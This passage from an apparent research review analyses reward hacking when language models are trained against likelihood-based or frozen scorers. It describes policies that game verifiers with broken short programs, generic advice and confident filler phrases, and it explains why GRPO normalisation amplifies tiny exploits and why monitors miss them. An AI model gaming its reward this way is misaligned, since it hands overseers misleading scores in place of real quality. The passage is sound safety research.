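Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the lift, so a lone lift of any size gets an advantage of √7, or 2.65, and each of the others gets −0.38. (Code usually adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation, but this matters only for extremely small lifts.) A search that ignored every string gaining less than 0.03 would miss exploits that this algorithm reinforces at full strength.

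The effect is this strong only when the other attempts tie. If their lifts vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, an extra 0.01 gives an advantage of only about 0.2. Noise within one group can easily outweigh that, but the advantage pushes in the same direction every time the phrase appears.

Some reward designs make ties common. Gurung and Lapata's stepped reward gives 0.5 to a plan that just reaches the lowest threshold and zero to anything below it. Before training, the average plan made the next chapter slightly less likely (an improvement of −0.06%), so many groups probably consisted mostly of zeros. One setting in *NOVER* gives 1 to the best attempt and 0 to all the others, so the best attempt earns the full 2.65 from this part of the reward however narrow its lead, even if the other attempts don't tie.

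Subtracting a no-reasoning baseline doesn't help here either. *NOVER* proves that using the percentage improvement in perplexity instead of perplexity changes only the sign of the normalised advantages.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues subtract an average but don't divide by the standard deviation. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, also leave out the division, because it biases training according to how hard each question is. Without it, a lift of 0.01 counts a hundredth as much as a lift of 1. This protects training only while larger honest gains are available, because common optimisers such as Adam rescale their updates, so the model can still learn from small gains when every gain in a run is small.

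### Sampling, directed search and training on the same kind of verifier

Reddy and Karmakar compared random sampling with directed search against frozen verifiers. The verifiers use surface features, such as which operations a program contains, to predict whether it is correct. Running the program gives its true quality. Like a likelihood scorer, each verifier gives a fixed score that only partly tracks what the designer wants, though it doesn't measure likelihood.

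In a small test with programs of four operations, best-of-n selection helped until about n = 512. By n = 2,048, the quality of the chosen program had fallen to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. A directed search, which tried 16 small changes at each step and kept the best, reached the verifier's highest scores within about 15 steps, or 240 candidates. The quality of its program then stayed at 0.18 for the rest of the 250 steps. The same search guided by real execution reached a quality of 0.87.

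In a larger test with about ten billion possible programs, sampling looked much safer. The programs the weaker verifier chose had a quality of 0.191 at n = 256 and 0.184 at n = 4,096, not a significant decline. But three kinds of directed search all ended on programs that the frozen verifier overrated by 0.26 to 0.28. Someone who checked only whether quality fell as the sample grew would have missed the problem.

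When Reddy and Karmakar tested language models that judge code without running it, ordinary sampling turned up errors that a directed search had missed. They asked a model to write subtly wrong code that would fool the judge, but most of the code it wrote was correct. When the model was shown the judge's score after each of four revisions, its scores fell. Yet among 32 honest attempts at each problem, the one that the weaker judge overrated most was overrated by 0.53 on average. Reddy and Karmakar conclude that selecting among honest attempts is a greater danger than persuading the judge. The 0.53 figure overstates that danger, because they used the true quality to pick those attempts, and an optimiser has only the judge's score. But it does show that the policy was already writing the kind of overrated code that the directed search failed to produce.

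They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO for 400 steps against a frozen verifier of the first kind. The verifier's average score rose from 0.44 to 0.62. The share of tests that the programs actually passed peaked at 0.62 and then fell to 0.06, as the policy settled on broken programs of about 17 tokens. If each step used one group of eight, the whole run would have made only 3,200 attempts.

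The policy ended at a KL divergence of 1.35 from the starting model. If that is an average per token, as training code usually reports it, the policy had moved about 23 nats over a 17-token program, which is as far as choosing the best of 25 billion samples would move it. This was a single run with a deliberately crude verifier, and nobody searched that verifier for exploits before training. So the experiment shows how quickly training can find a flaw, but not how often training succeeds where a search has failed.

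### What training on likelihood rewards has produced

Ranard did no training, and nobody appears to have trained a policy on that equation reward since. The closest published case with a frozen scorer is the next-chapter reward of Gurung and Lapata. In the original work, human judges preferred the trained model's chapters on almost every measure. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025) later reported in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* that training on this reward led the policy to repeat generic writing advice, such as "the chapter is interesting", instead of making specific plans.

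Such advice is close to a content-free universal string, written in ordinary English that a search over arbitrary tokens would be unlikely to try. Gurung and colleagues describe the outcome as a form of mode collapse, in which a policy's outputs become nearly identical. They don't report how much the advice alone raised the score, so it may not have been a strong exploit. It didn't have to be strong, at least under a reward based on raw improvement, because the average plan did slight harm before training and a bland plan with no effect would already have scored above average.

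Their remedy is to subtract a multiple of the improvement that the same plan gives to a random chapter from another book, so a phrase that makes all prose more likely earns little reward. The ratio of distinct words to total words in the plans was 0.136 with the new reward and 0.046 with the old one. However, the scorer reads the original book's story information in both cases. Advice such as "keep the same characters and style" might therefore still earn a reward without containing any plan, because it could raise the real chapter's probability and lower the random chapter's.

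The gains in this task are also tiny. Training raised the new score from 0.067% to 0.666%, a gain of about 0.006 nats per token. An exploit worth 0.03 nats per token would be five times as large as the total gain from training.

*NOVER* reports two failures in early versions of its reward. In one, the reasoning became overlong and garbled, and in the other it shrank to almost nothing, such as a keyword naming the problem's subject. The paper attributes both to a mismatch between the improving policy and the model that scored it.

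The reward formula may also have contributed to the overlong reasoning. It divides the answer's average surprise by 1 + log(length of the reasoning) before converting it to perplexity. Suppose the average surprise is 1.0 after 100 tokens of clear reasoning. Dividing by 5.6 gives 0.178. If 1,000 tokens of garbled reasoning raise the surprise to 1.3, dividing by 7.9 gives 0.164, so the garbled version ranks higher even though it makes the answer less likely. No search for strings that raise the answer's probability would find this exploit, because it comes from the formula, not the scorer.

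Moving the scorer towards the policy every 100 steps greatly reduced both failures, although overlong reasoning still appeared occasionally. Two other changes let runs partly recover from failures: giving no reward to badly formatted attempts, and adding a bonus for beating other attempts on both perplexity and length. With all the changes, the paper reports more than 200,000 steps without either failure.

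This long run included at least 1.6 million attempts if each step drew at least one new group of eight. But the evidence given for its stability is the length of the reasoning and the diversity within groups. A short, well-formed phrase that primed the scorer wouldn't show up as a change in length, and the bonus for brevity would reward it further. The paper's good accuracy results come from runs of at most 5,000 steps.

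### Is very short reasoning a hack?

Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that training on log-probability shortened the reasoning in every setting. Its length later recovered when the answers were short and mathematical, but it stayed short when the answers were long, as the table shows. The lengths in the table include formatting tokens, and the last column is for ordinary supervised training on the answers, with no reasoning.

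| Model and data | Reasoning tokens, before and after | Perplexity, before and after | Perplexity, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, proofs | 474 → 9 | 3.62 → 3.04 | 3.04 |
| Qwen, proofs | 226 → 5 | 3.27 → 2.77 | 2.77 |
| Llama, general instructions | 134 → 14 | 3.85 → 2.56 | 2.56 |
| Qwen, general instructions | 84 → 17 | 4.04 → 2.44 | 2.44 |

Shortening the reasoning looks more like correct optimisation than hacking, because the answers did become more likely on examples outside the training set. The few remaining tokens don't seem to act as a priming string, because the trained models do no better than models with no reasoning. Before training, longer reasoning tended to go with a lower log-probability for the answer, so cutting it was a sound way to raise the reward. A length penalty and a stronger KL penalty each kept the reasoning long, but the models then performed worse.

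It is still a failure if the designer wanted a model that reasons. The reward is higher for likelier answers, and in these runs the policy was also the scorer, so it could make answers likelier by changing its own weights. Reasoning may improve results only after much longer training. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that Tang and colleagues, who trained about ten times as long with larger batches, eventually beat supervised training on long answers.

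With a frozen scorer, an empty string would gain nothing, so a policy could gain by shortening its text only while that text was hurting its score. In Ranard's design, the scorer also gets only the forecast and not the hidden reasoning, so training would shorten the reasoning only if shorter reasoning led to equally good forecasts.

In comparison, the policy plainly hacked the bonus for the likelihood of its own response. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, average log-likelihood rose from −1.50 to −0.68, while rated quality, which the bonus was supposed to measure, fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens.

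### How much does a clean training run count for?

A clean training run, meaning one with no hacking, is a failed search that uses the same optimiser and starting policy as the training we want to predict. In those respects it is better evidence than any token search, but it is only one trial. If runs with different random seeds are independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of runs with hacking is 95% after one clean run, 63% after three, 26% after ten and 5% after 59.

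These limits also apply only to runs of the same length. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a training run that rewarded correct final answers and proper formatting. The model wrote out its reasoning for about 23,000 steps. Then its responses grew very long, the reward dropped sharply, and the model settled on 9-token outputs, with the reward back at its earlier level. The paper calls this reward hacking, although the answers were as good as before. A run stopped at 20,000 steps would not have shown this change.

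Rentschler and Roberts trained a policy using as its reward the log-probability that a language model answers "Yes" when asked whether a solution is correct. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from about 30% to over 90%. When they trained far beyond that point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to repeat its final answer and to add phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

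Averaging the verdicts of four models didn't prevent this collapse, so averaging Ranard's two scorers might not protect a reward either. Showing the evaluator the correct answer on 1% of the problems largely prevented it. A reference-likelihood reward uses the correct answer on every problem, so a policy can't raise it just by sounding confident, but it could still raise it with text that makes every reference answer more likely.

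A run can also contain a hack that nobody notices. In Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, the rising reward didn't reveal the hack, and the human judges who preferred the trained model's chapters were not looking for generic plans. More runs in which researchers find no hack are not evidence against hacks that their checks can't catch.

### When the scorer changes during training

In *NOVER*, each synchronisation keeps 90% of the scorer's trained weights and takes 10% from the current policy. The scorer's original weights make up 35% of the mix after 1,000 steps and about 0.5% after 5,000. By then, a search run before training would describe a scorer no longer in use.

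Changing the weights during training can remove exploits as well as create them. A string that depends on a quirk of the original weights may stop working. But when the policy scores itself and trains directly on the reference answers, it can learn to predict those answers after whatever text it habitually writes. A stock phrase that did nothing at the start could then raise the reward, and no search of the original weights could have found that exploit.

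The benefit of updating the scorer seems to depend on what the updates are based on. Rentschler and Roberts found little difference in accuracy between an evaluator that changed with the policy and a frozen copy, and the long run that collapsed used the changing evaluator. Reddy and Karmakar refitted their verifier every 25 steps on a tenth of the policy's recent programs. The final pass rate was 0.40 when the labels came from running those programs and 0.29 when a language model supplied them. It was 0.06 with a frozen verifier and 0.46 for a policy trained directly on execution.

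At each refit, Reddy and Karmakar also measured the verifier's average error on the newly executed programs, as a possible warning sign of hacking. Over 15 refits, its rank correlation with the amount of hacking was only 0.06, although they had predicted that the two would rise and fall together.
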